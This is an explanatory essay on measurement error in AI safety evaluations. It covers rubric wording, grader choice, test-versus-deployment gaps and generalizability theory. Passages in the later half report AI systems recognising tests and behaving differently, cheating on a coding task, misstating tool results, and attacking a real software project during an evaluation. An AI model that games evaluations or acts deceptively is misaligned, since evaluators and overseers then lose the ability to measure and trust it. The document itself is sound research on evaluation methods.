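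The harmful-response rate depends on whether the rubric counts partial compliance as harmful. If 12% of responses comply fully and another 8% comply partially, the rate is 12% when only full compliance counts and 20% when partial compliance counts too. Averaging the two rates gives 16%, which is equivalent to counting each partial compliance as half a harm. That weighting may be sensible, but the evaluator should choose it deliberately, and reporting both rates is usually clearer.

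The threshold can also affect which model looks best. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety test for emotional-support chatbots, graded 57 conversations under a standard rubric and a stricter one that split each score into yes-or-no criteria. The mean score fell from 8.49 to 7.14 out of 10 and the order of the models changed. A rubric's author can move the threshold unintentionally, because writing a rubric involves many other choices. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists the type of scale, the weight of each criterion, how the criteria are combined and whether the grader may decline to answer.

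### Zhang's twelve versions of one rubric

The most direct test of wording in a safety evaluation is Zhang's *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026). Zhang collected responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label every response under each of 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

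Half of the instructions told the grader to break a response into separate claims and check each one, and the other half asked for a single overall judgement. Half of each group also gave the grader an expert persona. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, changing only the phrasing. For example, the grader was "a senior AI safety evaluator" in one version and "a seasoned content safety specialist" in another.

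| Model under test | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest | Shift across all 12 versions | Largest shift from rephrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 points | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 points | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 points | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
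| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

The 95% intervals are 20.4 to 28.7 for the 24.2-point shift and 16.4 to 24.0 for the 20.1-point shift. The deliberate differences had smaller effects than the phrasing. On average, overall judgements gave a rate about 3 points higher than claim-by-claim checks, and leaving out the persona added 1.5 points.

The gap between the highest and lowest rate tends to grow with the number of rubric versions tried, so the standard deviation across versions is a better guide to the error from using just one. For DeepSeek V3 it is 8.8 points, four times the 2.2 points that the usual formula gives for 400 prompts at that model's average rate. For GPT-4.1 it is 0.7 points, less than the 1.0 from the choice of prompts. An evaluator therefore can't assume that wording affects one model as much as it affects another.

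Rankings changed less than rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 versions, and any two versions disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The disagreements were among models with similar rates. GLM-5 looked worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine versions and better under two, with one tie. When Zhang resampled the requests, at least two versions disagreed about this pair in 83.6% of the samples. (With 12 versions to compare, two nearly equal models will often swap places somewhere.)

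The effect also depended heavily on the subject of the request. The rate of responses labeled harmful shifted by 39.6 points between versions for copyright requests, and by no more than 5.4 points for any other category. The rate for harassment didn't shift at all, because no response in that category was labeled harmful under any version. Copyright makes up a quarter of the 400 requests, so its shift moves the overall rate by about 10 points. The largest shifts in the other six categories would together move it by less than 3 points.

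Larsen's study of repeated responses also found copyright to be the least stable subject. Zhang's definition may be part of the reason. The phrase "actionable information" suits a request for bomb-making instructions, but when somebody asks for the text of a copyrighted song, the harm is in reproducing the text. The grader has to guess how the definition applies, and small changes in phrasing can change the guess. If so, much of the apparent effect of wording comes from a gap in the definition, which a sentence about copyright might fill.

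Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version of the instructions is right. It used one response per request, one benchmark and one main grader, which was also one of the six models under test. A follow-up used three graders but gave each one different versions, so it can't separate the effect of the grader from that of the wording. Zhang also never reran identical instructions to see how many labels would change anyway. The paper's tables are inconsistent on GLM-5's shift, which is 18.6 points in the main results but 6.4 in a later check on unreadable verdicts, for what should be the same calculation.

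The third phrasing gave the highest rate in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and instruction type and tied for highest in two more, which is too consistent to be random noise. Zhang intended the three phrasings to be equivalent, but the grader scored more strictly under the third. Without the third phrasing, the largest shift from rephrasing drops from 20.1 points to 11.5.

### Paraphrases that people had checked

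A better test of wording would first establish that the paraphrases are equivalent. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did this for graders that label the actions of AI agents as safe or unsafe. Three people compared each paraphrase of a safety policy with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and risk tolerance. A paraphrase passed only if all three found all six points unchanged.

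The graders then labeled the same records of agent behaviour under the original policy and three kinds of paraphrase. One changed the sentence structure, one swapped in synonyms, and one moved the exceptions into a separate section at the top. Weng and colleagues ran the original policy three times and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between identical runs. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks.

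| Grader | Verdicts that changed between identical runs | Extra changes, all paraphrases | Extra changes, moved exceptions | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

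I don't think Weng and colleagues' numbers support their conclusion that graders respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". Changing the threshold altered between a third and two thirds of the verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. Paraphrases added at most about 10%. GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier model in the study, changed its verdicts no more often under a paraphrase than on a rerun with the same wording.

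The threshold figures are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test, because strict and lenient human labels differ on half of the cases sampled from the main dataset but on only about a tenth of the full dataset.

These effects of wording are much smaller than Zhang's. A 20-point shift in the rate means that at least 20% of the verdicts changed. One likely reason is the human check, which would probably have caught a plainly stricter paraphrase. Another is the subject matter. The designs also differ. Weng and colleagues wrote separate paraphrases for each record, so a strict paraphrase of one could offset a lenient paraphrase of another. In a real test, every response is judged against the same text, so any strictness in it affects the whole rate.

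### Rubrics written by different authors

One person wrote all of Zhang's versions, and a model wrote the paraphrases for Weng and colleagues, each time from a single policy. Neither study shows what would have happened if somebody else had written the rubric from scratch. It would be simple in principle to have several safety teams write rubrics from the same brief and one grader apply them all to the same responses, but no published safety study appears to have done this. There is therefore no measured value to compare with the 4-point standard deviation between rubrics that the company's example assumed at the start.

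For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two people independently write a rubric for each of 1,147 requests, which would have been enough to measure how much human writers differ. But a senior reviewer then merged each pair, keeping only the criteria on which both writers agreed, and the paper doesn't report how much was dropped.

The researchers did compare human-written and model-written rubrics. Graders had to pick the better of two responses, mostly from pairs chosen because the worse response looked better, for example by being longer or more confident. On the safety pairs, two graders without a rubric were right about 33% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Graders were right 25% to 39% of the time with model-written rubrics and 89% to 95% of the time with human-written ones. There were only about 80 safety pairs, so each figure near 33% has a standard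 error of about 5 points, which is too large to tell whether model-written rubrics helped or hurt. The difference between human-written and model-written rubrics is far too large to be due to chance.

The model-written rubrics missed between 46% and 74% of the criteria that people had written. In one example, the user requested code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which can't be done. The human-written rubric required the response to acknowledge this. The model-written rubric was a checklist for the finished code, so it rewarded a response that falsely claimed to cover every query and penalized one that acknowledged the task was impossible.

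A model-written rubric can also be worse than none. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 difficult pairs of responses about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with one it had written after seeing only the task. When it also saw sample responses before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. The same three figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 57.4%, 41.5% and 56.0%, so for that model the samples only recovered most of the lost accuracy. Both models are old by now. In a safety test, showing sample responses to the rubric writer also risks tailoring the criteria to the models that produced those responses.

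Models also score the same texts differently when each writes its own rubric. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three models each write a rubric for 100 writing tasks and score the same texts with it. The correlation between their scores averaged 0.22 for texts by one model and 0.25 for texts by another. When the three had to use the same five headings, such as "Structure" and "Language", but still wrote their own criteria, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70. Agreement between graders can therefore come largely from a shared outline. Each model graded with its own rubric, so differences in grading account for part of the low correlation. The study also had no human scores to show whose rubric was better.

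Rubrics that the same model writes for the same task can produce different results. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three rubrics for each programming task from identical instructions. A submission's score varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric (average standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020). The rubrics were nearly equally good overall at separating correct submissions from incorrect ones, but not on each task. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested whether deliberately misleading answers could exploit model-written rubrics. The result for 27 of 45 hard tasks depended on which of an Opus model's drafts the researchers used.

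Some evidence suggests that rubric authors agree more about what is bad than about what is good. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) altered responses to fail an expert's rubric, then scored them on rubrics written by models. The altered responses failed 40% to 65% of the model-written criteria they had passed before. Responses altered to pass the expert's rubric gained much less. Graders in a harmful-response test mostly have to recognize bad responses, so rubric authors may differ less there than these studies of writing and coding suggest, but nobody seems to have checked.

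### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

One remedy is to score every response against a fixed checklist. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model converts a human rubric into a checklist once, and the evaluator then locks the file. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence. A final step uses 200 human-scored examples to match the results to the human scale. Agreement with human essay scores rose from 0.46 with direct scoring to 0.71, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. The scores stayed fairly stable when the researchers paraphrased or reordered the rubric.

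Locking itself may have contributed little to agreement, which was 0.68 without it (standard error 0.05). Locking also preserves any flaw in the original rubric, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. A model that converted the rubric again might produce a different checklist, so the claim is tied to the locked checklist, and locking doesn't show how much the choice of checklist mattered.

An explicit specification can make graders nearly interchangeable. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that the choice among six graders explained 0.2% of the variance in exam scores. But nearly all the benefit came from having the official answer, and tests for harmful responses have no official answer.

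Having several people write rubrics independently is the only remedy that measures how much scores vary with the author. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across rubrics, averaging over five authors lowers the company's full standard error from 4.4 to 2.5 points. Five authors give only a rough estimate of the spread, however, because the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The authors also have to agree on a definition of harm first, or the average will combine answers to different questions. If they all trained in the same field, they may overlook the same problems. Merging their drafts into one, as *RubricBench* did, may produce a better rubric, but it hides the disagreement that the evaluator needs to measure.

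Publishing a rubric's full text takes almost no effort, shows readers the threshold and the definition, and lets other teams apply the same rubric. Zhang recommends releasing the exact instructions and the grader's name. Publishing the text before testing also prevents an evaluator from trying 12 phrasings and reporting DeepSeek V3's 13% instead of its 38%.

A grader may not apply the published rubric as written, however. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed a criterion in a rubric for health conversations, which should have reversed the grader's verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. The safety graders in the policy study did follow changes in threshold, so this failure isn't universal, but an evaluator should test for it.

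Weng and colleagues propose publishing the results of such tests on a "Judge Card", which shows how a grader responds to paraphrases and to changes in threshold. The separate results are more useful than the card's combined score. GPT-5.6-sol scored only 0.54 out of 1, even though paraphrases changed its verdicts no more often than reruns did. Its score was low partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases. The card also has to be redone for each policy. Of the four smaller graders, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to paraphrases under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

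Finally, an evaluator can grade the same responses under several wordings and report the range, preferably with the standard deviation and the number of wordings. This needs no new responses from the model under test. The range covers only the wordings tried, which will probably be similar if one person wrote them all, and it doesn't show which end is closer to the truth. People could help by labeling only the responses whose verdicts change, as Zhang suggests. For DeepSeek V3, that would be at least about 100 of the 400 responses. Many of them would be about copyright, and someone would have to decide what counts as harm there before labeling could start.

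## Differences between test prompts and real use

Suppose the company has settled on a rubric, and several independent graders agree that its model responded harmfully to 100 of the 500 test prompts. The evaluators wrote every test prompt to ask for something dangerous, while most users want help with an email or a recipe. The 20% rate of harmful responses on the test therefore can't be taken as the rate in real use.

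### Weighting each kind of prompt by its share of traffic

Imagine sorting everything users send into kinds. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of the traffic and draws harmful responses at a rate rₖ, then

rate in use = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + … = Σ wₖrₖ

A test has the same structure, but its weights are the shares the evaluators chose. The company gave equal weight to five kinds of dangerous request. Suppose that most of the dangerous requests in its logs are about drugs and self-harm. The table gives results under both sets of weights for models A and B, which responded harmfully to 100 and 115 of the 500 prompts. The rates and shares for each kind are invented.

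| Kind of request | Model A's rate | Model B's rate | Share of the test | Share of users' dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 8% | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Weapons | 6% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Drugs | 36% | 24% | 20% | 40% |
| Stalking | 14% | 16% | 20% | 5% |
| Self-harm | 36% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| **Overall, test weights** | **20.0%** | **23.0%** | | |
| **Overall, traffic weights** | **30.6%** | **22.9%** | | |

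Model A looks safer on the test, but model B would give fewer harmful responses to the dangerous requests that users actually make.

Reweighting costs some precision. With nₖ independent prompts of each kind, the standard error of the reweighted rate is

√( Σ wₖ² rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ )

For model A this is 2.7 points, up from 1.8, because 80% of the weight now falls on only 200 prompts. The shares also come from a sample of traffic, which adds some error.

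The calculation also assumes that the test prompts of each kind resemble real requests of that kind. If users tend to mention self-harm late in a long conversation but the test prompts mention it in the first line, the 36% may be wrong for real users, and changing its weight won't correct it.

A more serious problem is that the table covers only dangerous requests. Suppose these make up one in 1,000 of all messages. Model A would then give about 31 harmful responses to dangerous requests per 100,000 messages overall. Its rate of harmful responses to the other 99.9% of messages is unknown because the test included none of them. If that rate is one in 10,000, those messages add another 10 harmful responses per 100,000. If it is one in 1,000, they add 100, and most harmful responses come from kinds of use that the evaluators never tried.

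Reweighting can't solve this, because the test provides no rate for traffic it doesn't cover. If that traffic is a share u of the total, the overall rate in use could be anywhere from the covered traffic's contribution to that contribution plus u. Here, the range is 0.03% to 99.93%. The upper end is implausible, but ruling it out requires a reason from outside the test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that finding zero harmful responses on a test puts no upper limit on their rate in deployment unless the evaluator assumes some link between test prompts and deployment prompts. In principle, all the harm could come from prompts that are nearly absent from the test but very common in deployment.

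### The distance between benchmarks and ordinary traffic

Bandana Kaur, who wrote that paper, also measured how much two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared them with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She calculated similarity in two ways, from the words that prompts share and from a neural network's representation of their meaning.

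Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second, while their similarity to the user queries was 0.057 and 0.055. Using both benchmarks doesn't obviously help, since on two other measures they were about as far from each other as from ordinary traffic.

LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary use, and Kaur stresses that the result doesn't show how much benchmark prompts differ from those of real attackers. A benchmark of harmful requests could resemble what attackers send even if it is far from everyday queries, which is what its designers intended. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

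Distance between texts also doesn't show that harm rates differ. For that, an evaluator needs rates from both a test and real use, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, provide for several OpenAI models. One of OpenAI's regular tests, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts that drew bad responses from earlier models. GPT-5.4's results on it look very different from its record with users:

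| Type of harmful content | Unsafe responses on Challenging Prompts | Rate in use, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The harassment rate was over 300 times higher on the test than in real use, as expected from prompts chosen to cause trouble. But the test also gave the wrong order of frequency for violent and sexual content. Violent content was two and a half times as common as sexual content on the test but one-eighth as common in real use. Two types of harm occurred in real use but never on the test.

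### Simulating a deployment with earlier conversations

A developer with access to its own traffic can avoid choosing weights by drawing test prompts at random from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI studied one such method, called deployment simulation.

One method of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release starts with conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying information removed. Researchers pick a user message at random, keep the conversation only up to that point, and have the new model write the next response. Model graders label that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content, such as harassment, and deceptive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The share of responses with each label is the forecast. After release, the same graders label a sample of the model's real responses to show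 how accurate the forecast was.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases), the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. The behaviours ranged from a few cases per 100,000 responses to several hundred, so any forecast that separates common behaviours from rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

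Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts on 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of these concerned extremism, where Challenging Prompts had elicited no unsafe responses from any model and so couldn't show a change. With so few cases, the size of the simulation's advantage is uncertain.

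The simulation did not beat a forecast of no change overall. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, with a score based on how improbable each forecast made the observed counts. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Some of the individual forecasts explain why:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
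|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple, but its poor forecast for invented facts roughly offset this success. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall steeply, but it tripled, ending up at 21 times the forecast.

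Williams and colleagues note that the simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but did worse on most of the others. This is somewhat reassuring, since large changes matter most. But a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change, so it can't choose the better forecast for each behaviour.

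The simulation also gave more accurate rates than Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they say it shouldn't count as confirmatory.

Agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't show that either is correct, because both rely on the same graders. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 50,000, it would add 2 per 100,000 to both. Comparing them wouldn't reveal this error, even though it would be over half of the 3.7 per 100,000 measured for GPT-5.4 on self-harm.

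### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can miss because users' conversations changed between the two models or because the simulated environment differed from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. Comparing this rerun with the forecast and with the actual rate splits the error into two factors:

forecast / actual = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / actual)

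The forecast and the rerun use the same model in the same simulated environment, so the first factor reflects only the change in conversations. That change includes the earlier model's replies, which GPT-5.4 had to continue from in the forecast. The rerun and the actual rate are both based on GPT-5.4's conversations with its own users, so the second factor reflects the environment. The two factors can partly cancel. If the change in conversations doubled the forecast and the environment cut it to a quarter, the forecast would be half the actual rate.

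The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this, but the forecasts above predate the fix.

Tools are harder to simulate because a coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and its next step depends on the results. An evaluator can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, and reconstructing their earlier state is often impractical. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4 grader compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one.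 It initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

### Which users the forecasts describe

A random sample of real conversations supports claims only about the pool it was drawn from. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the models, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They left out employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and developers using OpenAI's API. They also left out Temporary Chats, the coding product Codex (except in the tool experiment), and any conversation with an attached file.

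In the weighted sum, these kinds of use have zero weight in the study and positive weight in deployment. They may differ from the rest on the behaviours that matter most. For example, someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to choose a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing. The pool also contains few examples of very rare harms, which random sampling will usually miss.

Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion article. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of a free chatbot agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had each of three models respond to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the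 time. That is better than chance, but a regulator would have trouble relying on it to compare two similar models. WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI models, so the data may work less well for other companies' products.

### Changes over time

The rate of a behavior in real use can change from one period to the next. Users find new applications, news events prompt new questions, and a more capable model attracts people with different tasks. Developers also change the product, for example by connecting new tools or editing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

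Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehaviour rates. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from that model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. They caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so users' habits weren't the only cause. A developer that measured one model in a week when its rate was low, and its successor in a week when the rate was high, could still mistake ordinary variation for a decline in safety.

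An evaluator with several months of logs can include week-to-week variation in the error estimate by treating each week as a cluster. Suppose weekly rates vary independently around 30 per 100,000 with a standard deviation of 8 (invented figures). Forecasting a future week from a single past week gives a standard error of √2 × 8, or about 11, no matter how many conversations were logged that week. Using the average of ten past weeks reduces the standard error to 8 × √1.1, or about 8.4.

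This works only if future weeks are like past ones. When usage is trending, old weeks introduce bias, and a shorter, more recent period may do better. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period but concluded that recent ones might have served them better. Neither a long nor a short period accounts for an abrupt change, such as the launch of a tool that lets the model spend users' money. No earlier conversation contains that tool, so the evaluator should state the date and the product's features as conditions of the claim.

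### Models that recognize a test

Tests differ from real use in what people ask and what tools the model has. A model may also respond differently to the same request because it suspects it is being tested.

Models are good at telling test prompts from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Deployment simulation removes most of these signs. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

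A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think of it unprompted. Alignment tests examine whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% of samples from one group of these tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Newer models seem to consider much more often whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

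A model that considers this possibility may reject it, or may accept it and behave no differently, so the 96% doesn't measure how far off the test results are. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little or nothing on how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the awareness made the model look safer or less safe.

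*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore widened the gap between the two models from 23 to 46 percentage points. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. If the pattern is real, a model's recognition that it is being tested can distort comparisons between models as well as the rates measured for each one.

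In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. The models had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model's beliefs about what the evaluators are looking for may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes a test. Evaluators can't correct for recognition by adding a few points to every harmful-response rate, because some rates might need to be lowered instead.

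An error bar can't account for this kind of bias either. Suppose the company's model responds harmfully to 20% of the 500 prompts when it suspects a test, but would respond harmfully to 30% of them if they came from a user. Every label comes from the test, so neither the variation among the labels nor a larger set of prompts would reveal the 10-point gap, just as they wouldn't reveal an unusual rubric's effect. The company could check for a rubric effect by having other people write new rubrics, but it can't check for this gap by setting up new conditions, because each one is another test. Adding and removing cues, as in the Fable experiment, shows how sensitive a model is to them, but doesn't show how it behaves in real use, since the 34% measured without the added line also came from a test.

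The most direct evidence comes from comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two. For a new model, this comparison is possible only after release. Until then, an evaluator can make the test resemble real use as closely as possible and report how often the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested.

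Harmful behaviour in a test still counts as evidence when the model thinks nothing in the test is real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided its targets were simulated, for reasons that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

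## Estimating all the sources in one statistical model

The company now has a standard error for its prompts and generations, and separate evidence about how much its rate changes with the grader and the rubric. A claim meant to hold across all four needs a single error bar that includes them. Evaluators can calculate one using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests. The method covers only conditions that evaluators can set up and vary, so it can't measure the gap between a test and real use.

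### From a small crossed study to a projection

The method has two stages. In a generalizability study (G-study), the evaluators test every combination of a modest number of prompts, graders, wordings and repeats, and estimate a variance component for each source. In a decision study (D-study), they use those components to calculate how precise any other design would be, without running it.

The G-study has to cross the sources, meaning that every grader uses every wording on every response. If one grader used only the first wording and another used only the second, nobody could tell whether a difference in their scores came from the grader or the wording.

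Suppose three graders label the same 100 responses and find 17%, 20% and 23% harmful. The variance of those three rates is 9 squared percentage points. Part of it is chance, because the graders disagree about individual responses and 100 responses are too few for the disagreements to cancel. If two graders typically disagree on 8% of responses, these disagreements give each label a variance of about 0.08/2 = 0.04, and give a rate based on 100 responses a variance of 0.0004, or 4 squared percentage points. The grader component is therefore about 9 − 4 = 5 squared percentage points, a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Statistical software does this subtraction for every source at once.

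For a rate averaged over P prompts, K generations per prompt, G graders and W wordings of the rubric, the projection is

variance of the rate = V(prompt)/P + V(generation)/(P × K) + V(grader)/G + V(wording)/W + interactions

The formula divides each component by the number of levels that the evaluators average over. For an interaction, it divides by the product of the numbers of levels, so V(grader × wording) is divided by G × W and V(prompt × grader) by P × G.

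*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the method on artificial data in which three language models rate 120 requests written by learners of English. Each model uses four wordings of one rubric and rates every request five times under each. Repeated runs of the same model and wording agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But when other models and wordings counted as acceptable alternatives, a single rating had a reliability of only 0.74. Running the same model and wording five times raised that to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88 and cost less.

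### The company's interval with graders and wordings included

Suppose the company's G-study finds that harmful-response rates have a standard deviation of 2 points across competent graders and 3 points across equivalent wordings of its rubric. Both figures are invented. The second is lower than the 4 points assumed earlier for rubrics in general because it covers only rewordings. This example omits interactions for now.

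With 500 prompts and a rate of 20%, the usual standard error is 1.8 points and the 95% interval is ±3.5 points. Including variance from the grader raises the standard error to √(1.8² + 2²) = 2.7 points and the interval to ±5.3 points. Including variance from the wording as well raises the standard error to √(1.8² + 2² + 3²) = 4.0 points and the interval to ±7.9 points.

| Prompts | Graders | Wordings | Usual 95% interval | 95% interval with graders and wordings |
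|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | ±3.5 | ±7.9 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 | ±1.1 | ±7.2 |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | ±3.5 | ±7.1 |
| 500 | 1 | 4 | ±3.5 | ±6.0 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | ±3.5 | ±5.0 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 4 | ±1.1 | ±3.7 |

Using ten times as many prompts barely narrows the interval, while using four graders and four wordings narrows it by more than a third. Extra wordings help more than extra graders here because the variance component for wording is larger, and the company would learn that only from the G-study.

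Sending every response to all 16 combinations would take 8,000 grader calls. The company could instead rotate the combinations, so that each one labels about 31 of the 500 responses. If there are no interactions, rotation gives the same ±5.0 with 500 calls.

In practice, graders probably do react differently to the same wording. If that interaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval for one grader and one wording grows from ±7.9 to ±8.8. With four graders and four wordings, the formula divides the interaction's variance by 16, and the interval grows only from ±5.0 to ±5.1.

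### Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark

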